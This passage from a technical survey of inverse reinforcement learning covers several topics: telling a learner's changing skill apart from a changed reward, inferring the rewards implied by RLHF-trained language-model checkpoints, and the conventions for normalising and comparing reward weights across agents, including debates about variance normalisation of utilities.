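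If the observer sees only actions, a single step is rarely enough to detect a changed reward. If the reward is fixed, the learner will next choose a₁ with probability 0.715; if it has changed, the probability is 0.686. With 1,000 choices from the new policy, the difference is about two standard errors. The learning rate may also have changed. Halving it would halve the movement of both weights, but it could not make w₂ move further than w₁, as the new reward does. The direction of an update is therefore better evidence of a changed reward than its size.

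### Updating the estimate after every action

Some methods revise the estimate continuously. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, had in mind tasks such as monitoring a person's movements over a long period, where storing and refitting all past observations would be impractical. Their observer keeps only the current weights and the latest observation. It predicts the agent's next action with a Boltzmann policy, sees what the agent does, and changes the weights by

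(c/τ) [∇Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∇Q(s, b)],

where a is the action taken, c is the observer's own step size and ∇Q is the rate at which an action's value changes with the weights. The update makes the observed action more probable. In the three-action example, ∇Q is simply the action's features. If the weights are zero, c = 0.02 and the agent takes a₁, then w₁ rises by 0.013 and w₂ falls by 0.007.

With several states, Q is the value of an action to an agent that behaves optimally afterwards, so it depends on the maximum over future actions. The maximum has no derivative where two actions are equally good, so Li and Burdick replace it with a smooth approximation. They calculate the values and their derivatives together by sweeping repeatedly through the states. In their simulations, the reward estimates became more accurate with more observations.

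Because the step size is constant, the influence of old actions fades and the estimate can follow a change. A larger step size corrects errors sooner but makes the estimate noisier. For the Boltzmann expert with weights (2, 1), a step size of 0.02 leaves a random error of about 0.1 in each estimated weight, and some combinations of errors in the two weights take about 1,250 choices to shrink by two thirds.

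Li and Burdick want an online method partly because a user's preferences may change in the long run. Their update treats every action as the choice of an agent that already knows the action values, so it doesn't distinguish a change in preferences from learning. Applied to the gradient learner, it would follow the table's drifting weights with a delay.

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a shorter timescale: inferring what someone wants before a single trajectory has finished, for instance to recommend shares to an investor after seeing a few days of trades. They complete the unfinished trajectory by simulating the current estimated policy from the latest observed state and action, because comparing only the trades so far with a simulated run of equal length would ignore what the investor is likely to do next. They then compare the completed trajectory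 with one simulated from the start, and take one step to adjust the reward. They also improve the policy by only one step each time, which makes the calculation fast enough to keep up with new observations. A penalty keeps the reward close to one learned beforehand from related tasks, since part of a single trajectory contains little evidence.

Liu and Zhu prove that, for a reward linear in its parameters, the observer's cumulative regret grows only as log T after T observations. Regret is the observer's total loss minus that of the best fixed reward parameters in hindsight. The guarantee assumes an expert with a fixed reward and a fixed policy. Their loss weights the observation at time t by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 the fiftieth action counts for about half a percent as much as the first. If the agent were learning during the trajectory, this would give most weight to its least skilled actions.

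### Rewards that vary over time

Neuroscientists have more reason to expect real changes, because hunger and fatigue alter what an animal wants. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few goal maps,

r_t(s) = Σ_k w_{k,t} u_k(s).

Each map u_k gives a reward to every place in the environment, and its weight changes with time. One map might reward only the place with water and another only the way home. The method assumes the weights follow a random walk with small steps, so they change little from one decision to the next. It alternates between estimating the maps and estimating the weights, each time making the recorded choices more probable under a maximum-entropy model.

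Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated grid of 25 squares with known rewards. From 200 trajectories of 50 steps, it recovered both reward maps and their changing weights, once they had corrected for the offset and scale, which behaviour does not determine. They then applied it to mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. For ten thirsty mice, which could find water at one of the end points, the method found a water map and a home map. The water was the most rewarding place at the start of a visit, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. Ten other mice had enough to drink and found no water in the labyrinth. Instead of a water map, the method found one that rewarded leaving home and exploring. On held-out trajectories from both groups, the changing rewards predicted the mice's choices much better than two methods with a fixed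 reward.

This comparison is good evidence that one fixed reward over locations is not enough, but it doesn't show that the mice's underlying preferences changed. A mouse that always wants water when thirsty and rest when tired has a constant reward if thirst and tiredness are part of the state. The model leaves them out, so their effects have to appear as changes in the weights.

Learning can also look like a change in reward weights. A model with changing weights and no account of learning, fitted to the gradient learner's policies, could reproduce the drift in the table and would predict held-out choices better than a fixed Boltzmann policy. Ashwood and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the procedure they used to group similar trajectories also removed roughly the first 25 visits of each mouse. They state that they were not trying to characterise learning. Their model also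 has no separate temperature, so if all the weights rose together, the animal could have become more consistent in its choices rather than more motivated by the rewards.

Other methods assume sudden changes. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between a small number of reward functions, and applies this to mice in the same labyrinth and in a dynamic two-armed bandit task. The bandit task is harder to interpret, because a mouse may also appear to have switched goals when it learns that the other option now gives more reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds the animal's history to a switching model, because mice base decisions on earlier choices and rewards as well as on their present state. Including history could help to separate learning from changed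 goals, since what an animal has learned depends on its past experience.

Letting the reward vary also makes it much harder to identify. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent has a known temperature and a policy π_t at each time t before a deadline. The formula of Cao and colleagues then becomes

r_t(s, a) = τ ln π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s')],

and the observer can choose a new function v_t at every time. For any sequence of policies with positive probabilities, some sequence of rewards therefore fits perfectly, so behaviour cannot refute an unrestricted model of this kind. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the choice by preferring rewards that switch as seldom as possible or that share a small set of features. Preferring few switches builds in a presumption that the reward is constant, which suits an observer who suspects that the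 learner's skill is changing. But the observer still has to model the learning, or the method will add switches to explain it.

### The reward implied by fine-tuning a language model

Language models are an unusually convenient case because developers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and compute the exact probability that each one gives to any reply. A prompt x acts as the state and a complete reply y as the action, and the episode ends after one reply.

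Many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a reward model r(x, y) to predict their judgements. They then train the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy π_ref. For each prompt the objective is

Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − τ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

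The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and τ is the KL coefficient. Papers on language models usually write this coefficient as β, but it acts as a temperature. If π_ref were uniform, the penalty would equal the usual entropy bonus up to a constant.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the known solution of this problem to express the reward in terms of the trained policy. Define

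π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = τ ln(π_new(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ ln Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r in the objective cancels the terms containing π_ref and leaves τ ln Z(x) − τ KL(π‖π_new). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π_new. So π_new is the optimal policy, and its log ratio to the starting policy gives the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

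For example, suppose there are three possible replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1.

| Reply | Reward | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Third | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |

Each log ratio is the reply's reward minus 1.03. An observer who looked only at the final probabilities would underestimate the differences in reward, because the starting model favoured the third reply.

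The missing constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, since both lead to the same optimal policy. The log ratio can therefore show that one reply to a question is better than another, but it can't compare the value of answers to different questions. If τ were unknown, the scale of the reward would also be undetermined.

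### Comparing two checkpoints

The formula applies to a model that has finished training. Suppose checkpoints A and B are each fully trained on their own rewards, r_A and r_B, with the same starting policy and the same τ. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

τ ln(π_B(y|x)/π_A(y|x)) = r_B(x, y) − r_A(x, y) + a constant for each prompt.

The log ratio between the checkpoints thus measures how the reward changed. If the two rewards were the same, it would be zero.

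Checkpoints from a single training run have usually not finished training, so the ratio between them can be large even though the reward is fixed. The gradient learner, for example, starts with a uniform policy, so at τ = 1 its log ratios to the start equal the weights in the first table. Between the tenth and twentieth steps they change by (1.07, 0.09), which makes a₂ look barely better than a₃. Between the hundredth and thousandth steps, w₁ rises by about 2.5 and w₂ hardly changes. Someone who mistook this second change for the training reward would conclude that a₂ was worthless.

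The ratio still describes precisely how behaviour changed. It is the reward for which training A with a KL penalty would end at B. Such a reward exists for any two models that can produce the same replies, even if neither was developed from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used this to compare Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

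Christian and colleagues found that the raw log ratio works badly in practice, because both models give tiny probabilities to thousands of meaningless replies and the logarithms of these probabilities can differ enormously. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities for that reply. They tested several such scores on a copy of Gemma that they had trained to favour ten words about authority, and this one recovered those words best. The weighted score shows where the models' behaviour differs most, but it is no longer the reward implied by the formula, because the weighting can change which replies rank highest.

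Christian and colleagues then asked models to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Compared with a small Gemma model, a small Llama model favoured "Freedom" most, while "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models. No training run turned one family into the other, so these scores measure a difference between models rather than a reward that anyone used.

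### IRL applied to trained language models

Several studies have inferred an explicit reward function from a trained model's replies. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text using PPO. They then looked for a weighted sum of the original model's internal features that scores non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original by a clear margin, and used this sum as the reward function.

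The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models. On one test, the smaller original model gave toxic replies 12.4% of the time. Training on the true reward lowered this to 6.7% and training on the recovered reward to 6.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the larger model, neither reward made much difference. The researchers fitted the rewards using 1,500 sentences already labeled toxic or non-toxic, so part of the accuracy may come from those labels rather than from what the trained model had learned.

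The study also shows that reward estimates can change as the observer's fitting progresses, even when the learner stays the same. Joselowitz and colleagues used the same language model throughout and saved the estimated reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these estimates classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

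Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to estimate a probability distribution over reward weights. They compared a detoxified model's replies with the original model's replies to the same prompts. They assumed that the detoxified model's reply was more likely to have the higher reward, with a probability that depended on the difference between the two rewards. The data arrived in five rounds, and the distribution after each round became the prior for the next. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the distribution narrowed every round and the estimates became more accurate.

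When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward estimate from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken, repetitive text. Training on estimates from later rounds, which used more data, reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did, without this side effect. The detoxified model stayed the same between rounds, so the estimate changed because of the added data.

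Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as evidence that the reward is becoming better identified, and they suggest that a widening distribution would reveal conflicts in the data. But the distribution should not widen with their method, because they approximate it with independent normal distributions, and under their model of the comparisons each new pair of replies can only reduce the optimal variances or leave them unchanged. The distribution would also have narrowed if the five rounds had come from five checkpoints with different rewards. To detect a real change, an observer would have to check whether the estimated weights move further between rounds than their uncertainty can explain.

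In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the log ratio without access to the models' probabilities. They gave a neural network five replies to the same prompt, four from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it, and trained the network to identify the one from after RLHF. A network that does this as well as possible gives each reply a score equal to the log ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The paper's formula for the reward omits the KL coefficient, so the scores are comparable to the original reward only up to scale.

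Beigi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the recovered scores and the true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The recovered scores put two replies in the same order as the true rewards 84% to 88% of the time. New models trained on the recovered scores won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, as judged by GPT-4, so their replies were nearly as good. The estimate again depended on the amount of data, with the rank correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.89 when the number of reply pairs increased from 5,000 to 50,000.

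These three studies compare a model before training with the same model after training. Their methods need only samples or features from two models, so they could also compare successive checkpoints. Comparing unfinished checkpoints would raise the difficulties described above.

### Following an estimate through training

Few studies follow an inferred reward from checkpoint to checkpoint. One is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which applies a model from psychology to polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The language model is told how many stars out of five the expert would give the cake, then chooses one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

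The psychological model treats each choice as a Boltzmann choice based on a weighted sum of three goals. The goals are to convey the true opinion, to make the listener feel good, and to give a particular impression of how the speaker balances honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues jointly estimated the three weights, the balance the speaker wants to project, and the temperature. In IRL terms, the goals are known features and their weights are the reward weights.

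Researchers trained models in eight ways, combining two base models (Qwen and Llama), two sets of feedback and two training algorithms. They estimated the reward weights at evenly spaced checkpoints. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the algorithm. Qwen models ended with more weight on conveying the truth than Llama models, whichever feedback they received. Feedback that stressed harmlessness produced more weight on the listener's feelings than feedback that stressed truthfulness and following instructions.

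The training signal was fixed during each run, so the early shifts cannot reflect a change in the developers' reward, though they could reflect a change in what the model itself favours. Estimating the temperature separately helps to avoid mistaking greater consistency for a change in priorities. But the gradient learner's ratio of weights changed while its reward stayed the same, so separating out the temperature does not remove every effect of learning. Fitting one set of weights to all the checkpoints, together with a model of the training algorithm, would be a stronger test.

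Murthy and colleagues also found that instructions change the estimates even without further training. When they told commercial models to make the listener feel good, the estimated weight on conveying the truth fell sharply. An observer therefore has to use the same prompts at every checkpoint, and even then the result may not hold for other prompts.

Christian and colleagues instead followed the training of reward models, which output scores directly, so rewards don't have to be inferred from behaviour. They trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 human preferences, and examined both every 1,000 steps. At first the Llama version gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and friendship. This gap narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stopped narrowing about a third of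 the way through training. In further runs with different amounts of data, they needed roughly 100,000 preferences or more to largely remove the gap.

In this case the function that changes is itself a reward function, so the change is real and not an artefact of inference. If developers updated such a reward model while using it to train a language model, the language model's reward would change during training. An observer who saw only the language model's replies would have to distinguish the effects of that change from those of the model's growing skill.

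## Putting reward weights on a common scale

An observer who has estimated reward weights for two agents may want to know which agent cares more about a feature such as safety. The two weights can't be compared directly, because each depends partly on assumptions and units that the observer chose. Researchers therefore rescale every agent's weights by the same rule, but which agent appears to care more can depend on the rule they choose.

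### What the raw numbers depend on

The overall length of an inferred weight vector w depends on the temperature τ or learning rate η that the observer assumes, because the observer can recover only w/τ from choices and only ηw from gradient steps. Each entry also depends on the units of its feature. For example, if a traveller's reward falls by 0.5 for every pound spent and by 0.2 for every minute of travel, it falls by 12 for every hour of travel. The weight on time is therefore smaller in magnitude than the weight on money when time is measured in minutes, but larger when it is measured in hours.

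Dividing all of one agent's weights by the same positive number preserves their signs, their ratios, and the order in which the reward ranks policies, so the choice of divisor doesn't matter for a single agent. When an observer compares two agents, each usually gets its own divisor, and the comparison can change with the rule used to choose it.

### The main schemes

In the table, abs(w) is the size of a weight without its sign, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i.

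| Scheme | Rescaled weight | Meaning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | wᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ²) | How closely w points along feature i | Changes if a feature is split in two |
| Absolute values sum to one | wᵢ / Σⱼ abs(wⱼ) | Share of the total weight | Noise in many small weights adds up |
| Largest entry one | wᵢ / maxⱼ abs(wⱼ) | Size relative to the largest weight | Agents with the same top feature always tie on it |
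| Reference feature k | wᵢ / abs(wₖ) | Worth of feature i in units of feature k | Unusable if the agent ignores feature k |
| Common temperature | wᵢ / τ | Effect on the log odds of a choice | Mixes strong preferences with consistent choices |
| Spread of features | wᵢσᵢ | Effect of a typical change in feature i | Depends on the data used to find σᵢ |
| Range of returns | wᵢ / (best return − worst return) | Effect relative to what is at stake | Depends on the environment and on extreme policies |

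Only the schemes based on a common temperature and on the spread of features keep information about the length of the weight vector. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* follows the usual practice of setting τ = 1 and treating the resulting rewards as in normalised units. In these units, adding 1 to an action's value multiplies its odds against any other action by e, or about 2.7. An agent with almost no preferences gets weights close to zero, whereas scaling its weights to unit length would magnify any noise in them.

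However, using a common temperature makes a more consistent agent appear to have stronger preferences. This matters for learners because they usually become more consistent with practice. At τ = 1, the gradient learner in the three-action example appears to have weights of (0.98, 0.40) after 5 steps and (5.02, 0.70) after 100. Scaling these to unit length gives (0.93, 0.38) and (0.99, 0.14), so two learners with identical rewards but different amounts of training would still appear to weight the second feature differently.

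Dividing a weight by the weight on a reference feature gives a ratio with a concrete meaning. Transport researchers divide the weight on travel time by the weight on cost to find the value of time. The traveller above loses 0.2 units of reward per minute and 0.5 per pound, so a minute is worth £0.40 and an hour £24. The temperature cancels out of this ratio. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, the calculation also requires exogeneity, which means time and cost must not be correlated with unobserved influences on the choice. If the faster trains are also more comfortable, the estimated value of time will include some of the value of comfort.

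Even a correct value of time doesn't show who cares more about time. A person who would pay £50 to save an hour may dislike travelling more than someone who would pay £24, or may have more money and miss £50 less.

### A ranking that depends on the scheme

Suppose agent A has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and agent B has weights (23, 9, 9, 9). The three simplest schemes give different results for which agent weights the first feature more heavily.

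| Scheme | A's first weight | B's first weight | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values sum to one | 0.50 | 0.46 | A |
| Unit length | 0.71 | 0.83 | B |
| Largest entry one | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The first feature has half of A's total weight and slightly less than half of B's. Scaling to unit length still gives B the larger weight on that feature, because the rest of B's weight is spread over three features while the rest of A's is all on one. This scaling squares the weights before adding them, so a given amount of weight counts for less when it is spread over several features. Under the third scheme, no weight can exceed 1, and both agents have a weight of 1 on the first feature.

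Changing the units of a different feature can also change the ranking. Suppose the second feature is time spent on some activity, and the weights above are per half-hour. The next table gives the first feature's normalised weight for A and B.

| Unit of the second feature | A's weights | B's weights | Sum to one | Unit length | Largest one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (23, 9, 9, 9) | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.71, 0.83 | 1, 1 |
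| Hour | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (23, 18, 9, 9) | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.72 | 0.5, 1 |
| Minute | (1, 0.03, 0, 0) | (23, 0.3, 9, 9) | 0.97, 0.56 | 1.00, 0.87 | 1, 1 |

With hours, B gives the first feature more weight under all three schemes. With minutes, A gives it more weight under two schemes, and the agents tie under the third. The agents' preferences and the units of the first feature do not change.

### Negative, small and overlapping weights

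Negative weights rule out some obvious formulas. The weights (3, −2, −1) add up to zero, so an observer cannot divide by their sum. Dividing by a negative reference weight reverses the whole reward, which turns everything the agent avoids into something it seeks. The formulas above use absolute values for this reason. Dividing by the largest absolute value turns (−5, 1) into (−1, 0.2), whereas dividing by the largest signed entry would leave the weights unchanged.

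Errors in estimating weights that should be zero change the scaled weights more when the scheme divides by the sum of absolute values than when it scales to unit length. Suppose an agent gives one feature a weight of 1 and ignores 20 others, and the observer estimates each weight with a standard error of 0.1. The 20 estimates that should be zero have an average absolute value of 0.08, so together they add about 1.6 to the sum. Dividing by the sum then reduces the important feature's weight from 1 to about 0.38. Scaling to unit length reduces it only to about 0.91, because squaring makes small errors smaller.

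A small reference weight is a more serious problem. In the three-action example, the true ratio w₁/w₂ is 2, but a 95% confidence interval for it typically runs from about 1.4 to 6.2 after 100 choices by a Boltzmann expert, and from about 1.7 to 2.4 after 1,000. If another agent ignored the second feature, its estimated w₂ would be pure noise, and the ratio might be 5 in one sample and 50 in the next. The reference should therefore be something every agent has reason to care about, such as money or energy, and the observer should choose it before seeing the estimates.

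When features overlap, behaviour may not determine their separate weights. Suppose the last three features in the reversal example are always equal to each other. Only the sum of their weights then affects B's choices, so (23, 9, 9, 9), (23, 27, 0, 0) and (23, 40, −13, 0) describe the same reward. When the weights are scaled to unit length, the first weight is 0.83, 0.65 or 0.48, depending on which version the estimation method returns. When they are scaled so that their absolute values sum to one, it is 0.46 for the first two versions but 0.30 for the third. Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder form of the same problem.

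When features always add up to the same number, the weights can also contain an offset that behaviour does not reveal, as in the grid world of Ramponi and colleagues, where the five regions have weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. Adding 1 to all five changes no decision in runs of fixed length, but it raises the best region's weight from 0.76 to 0.87 once the weights are scaled to unit Euclidean norm. The observer has to fix the offset before choosing a scale, for instance by setting one region's weight to zero.

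### Scaling by spread or by returns

Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes the feature's units. Switching from minutes to hours, for example, multiplies the weight by 60 and divides the standard deviation by 60, so the product stays the same. This rescaling can also change which features look important. In the driving simulator of Ramponi and colleagues, the true weights, scaled to a vector of length 1, were 0.998 for a crash and 0.0017 for each time step. Suppose trip times have a standard deviation of 100 steps and one trip in 100 ends in a crash, so the crash feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The rescaled weights are then 0.17 for time and 0.10 for crashes, so time accounts for more of the variation in reward between trips.

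Under this scheme, a learner's rescaled weights can change even when its reward does not. If the driver improves until only one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, the rescaled weight on crashes falls to about 0.01. An observer can avoid this by calculating the standard deviations once, from a fixed set of situations, and using them for all agents and all stages of training.

Rescaling each weight separately does not account for overlap between features. The observer can account for it by dividing w by the standard deviation of the whole reward, √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features over the same fixed set of situations. This divisor is the same for all versions of B's weights that describe the same reward. Scaling w to unit length is equivalent, up to a constant factor, when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

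The range of returns has the same advantage and is also unaffected by shaping. In the two-state example, policies starting from A earn between 0 and 1 under the plain reward and between 6 and 7 under the shaped one, so the range is 1 in both cases. Scaling the largest reward to 1 would instead divide the plain reward by 1 and the shaped reward by 6. But the range depends on the environment. Adding a cliff that no competent agent would approach can greatly lower the worst return for an agent whose reward penalises falling. This shrinks all of that agent's normalised weights but doesn't change those of an agent indifferent to falling.

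### Reference actions in economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, in which a person repeatedly picks one of several options, usually resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping with an anchor action, or reference action, whose reward they assume is known. In Kang's example, a bus operator decides when to replace an engine, and the model takes the reward for replacing it as known. Another natural reference is an outside option, such as buying nothing, with a reward of zero.

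*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats this convention as one member of a family. The researcher picks a reference policy ν and a function g, and requires

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

in every state. If ν always chooses the same action, this is the reference-action convention. If ν chooses evenly among the actions and g is zero, the rewards in each state average zero. The researcher can also specify the long-run value of the reference policy in each state, which determines g. If other data show what people received when they followed ν, those data can supply g directly.

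Any member of the family selects exactly one reward. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, turn this into a practical method. They first estimate the agent's policy π, which is an ordinary classification problem. They then calculate the action values q that the reference policy ν would have if the reward were ln π − g, and obtain the normalised reward as

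r(s, a) = g(s) + q(s, a) − Σ_b ν(b|s) q(s, b).

In the two-state example with τ = 1, suppose ν chooses evenly and g is zero. Under the log-policy reward, ν has a value of −1.51 in A and −1.71 in B. Staying in A once is worth −0.88 + 0.5 × (−1.51) = −1.635. This is 0.125 below the value of A, so the normalised reward for staying there is −0.125. The table compares the result with two reference-action conventions.

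| State and action | Moving set to 0 | Staying set to 0 | Average set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| B, move | 0 | −2 | −0.625 |

All three rewards produce the same policy because they differ only by shaping. Kang calls the reference action a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. A researcher needs to justify the choice among the three rewards only when making predictions for different transition probabilities or a different discount factor.

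The convention also affects comparisons between people. Suppose one person gets a reward of 3 from a concert and 2 from an evening at home, and another gets 1 and 0. Setting the reward for staying home to zero gives both of them a reward of 1 for the concert. The researcher can then compare how much each person prefers the concert to staying home, which may be what they want to know, but can't tell who enjoys the concert more. A reference action also doesn't fix the scale of the reward, which still depends on the assumed temperature.

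### Normalisation in a recent experiment

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) use several of these conventions in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They infer the rewards of many agents in the same environment, pooling the data by assuming that all the agents' policies are built from a few shared patterns. They tested the method on up to 128 simulated agents with random reward weights. In Highway, a driving environment, the weights covered speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes, and they scaled each agent's weights to unit length. In FourRooms, where agents collect coloured objects, they used non-negative weights and scaled them so that the largest was one.

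These are the weights Tran and colleagues built into the agents, not weights recovered from behaviour. The two schemes create different populations. All the Highway agents have weight vectors of the same length. In FourRooms, an agent rewarded for only one colour has a vector of length 1, while one rewarded equally for all four has a vector of length 2 and gets the full reward for every object it collects.

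The inference method has no access to the features. It assumes τ = 1 and recovers a reward for every state and action, with an average of zero in each state. Tran and colleagues apply the same convention to the true rewards, then measure the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards, which ignores overall scale and shift. With 128 agents and 500 decisions from each, the correlation in states that an agent had not itself visited was 0.88 in Highway, 0.53 in FourRooms and 0.78 in RecSim, a simulated recommendation service. Applying the method of van der Laan and colleagues to each agent separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18.

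Both rewards must use the same convention, because shaping can change the correlation between them. In the two-state example, the reward with moving set to zero correlates at 0.80 with the reward that averages zero, but at only 0.13 with the reward that has staying set to zero, although all three fit the agent perfectly.

The correlation is also unaffected by errors in scale. The simulated users in RecSim choose at a temperature of 0.1, so a method that assumes τ = 1 should return rewards about ten times too large, with the same correlation. Correlation is a reasonable test of whether the method finds the right pattern of rewards, but it would not support a claim that one user wants something more strongly than another. All the agents must also satisfy the same normalisation, an assumption that Tran and colleagues hope to relax in later work.

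### Equal length and equal strength

Any two weight vectors are equally long after an observer scales them to unit length, so their equal length is no evidence that the agents' preferences are equally strong. An agent with weights (2, 1) and τ = 1 behaves exactly like one with weights (20, 10) and τ = 10, and both have the same normalised weights.

We could not tell from the agents' code alone which agent has stronger preferences. One programmer might have written a reward of 2 where another wrote 20, but multiplying every reward and the temperature by ten only changes the units. To compare the agents, we would also need a definition of strength of preference that doesn't depend on those units.

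Economists and philosophers know this as the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. A utility function represents each person's preferences, but its unit is arbitrary, so the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's has no meaning given the two functions alone. The same difficulty arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to compare how much is at stake under each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues focus on moral theories but think their arguments are relevant to both problems.

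The best-known proposal is to give each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option to 0 and the sum over all options to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the choice need not be arbitrary, because a good rule should give each person or theory an "equal say" in the decision. They conclude that equalising the variance of the utilities does this best.

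The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose Ann and Ben rate ten films. Ann gives five of them 1 and the other five 0. Ben gives one film 1, one film 0 and the remaining eight 0.5. They are choosing between Ben's favourite, which Ann rates 0, and another film that Ann rates 1 and Ben rates 0.5. Both sets of ratings already run from 0 to 1, so the first rule adds them up, and the other film wins by 1.5 to 1. The second rule divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ann and about 0.22 for Ben. Ben's favourite then wins by 4.47 to 4.24.

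Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the first rule gives too much influence to people or theories that put nearly everything into two extreme categories. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer at the door, even if her family would die as a result.

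They also give a geometric argument for variance. A person's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who rates all options equally has no influence on the choice, so the distance from a person's point to the nearest point with equal coordinates can measure that person's influence. If this is the straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so equal influence means equal variance.

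Measuring distance by the sum of absolute differences leads instead to equalising the average distance from the median, and measuring it by the largest difference leads back to equalising the range. For weight vectors, straight-line distance, the sum of absolute differences and the largest difference correspond respectively to setting the length, the sum of absolute values and the largest entry to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice, but they find it the most natural because it treats all directions alike.

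Their second argument comes from voting theory. Giving a theory slightly more weight improves the decision by that theory's own standards, and only variance normalisation makes this gain equal for all theories. If one instead counts only how often the extra weight changes the decision, the argument supports equalising the average difference between pairs of options.

### Objections to variance normalisation

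*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows that variance normalisation can require a plan that is worse according to every theory involved. In the paper's example, a person's confidence shifts slightly between two moral theories, but the same numbers work for Ann and Ben. On Monday they can go to a concert, worth 5 to Ann and 1 to Ben, or have dinner, worth 4 to each. On Tuesday they can have dinner or go to a football match, worth 1 to Ann and 5 to Ben. Ann's utilities get slightly more weight on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday.

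If they equalise the variances separately each evening, Ann's gain of 1 from the concert counts as much as Ben's loss of 3, so Ann's extra weight leads them to choose the concert. On Tuesday they choose the match in the same way. Each gets a total of 6 over the two evenings, but would have got 8 from dinner on both.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues already prefer to calculate the variance across all the decisions a person might face, partly because calculating it separately for each decision can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In the example, Ann's four utilities have the same variance as Ben's, so dinner would be chosen both times. Gustafsson replies that Tuesday's decision should not depend on options that are no longer available. If the calculation covers every possible option, the variance may not exist for theories that set no limit on value.

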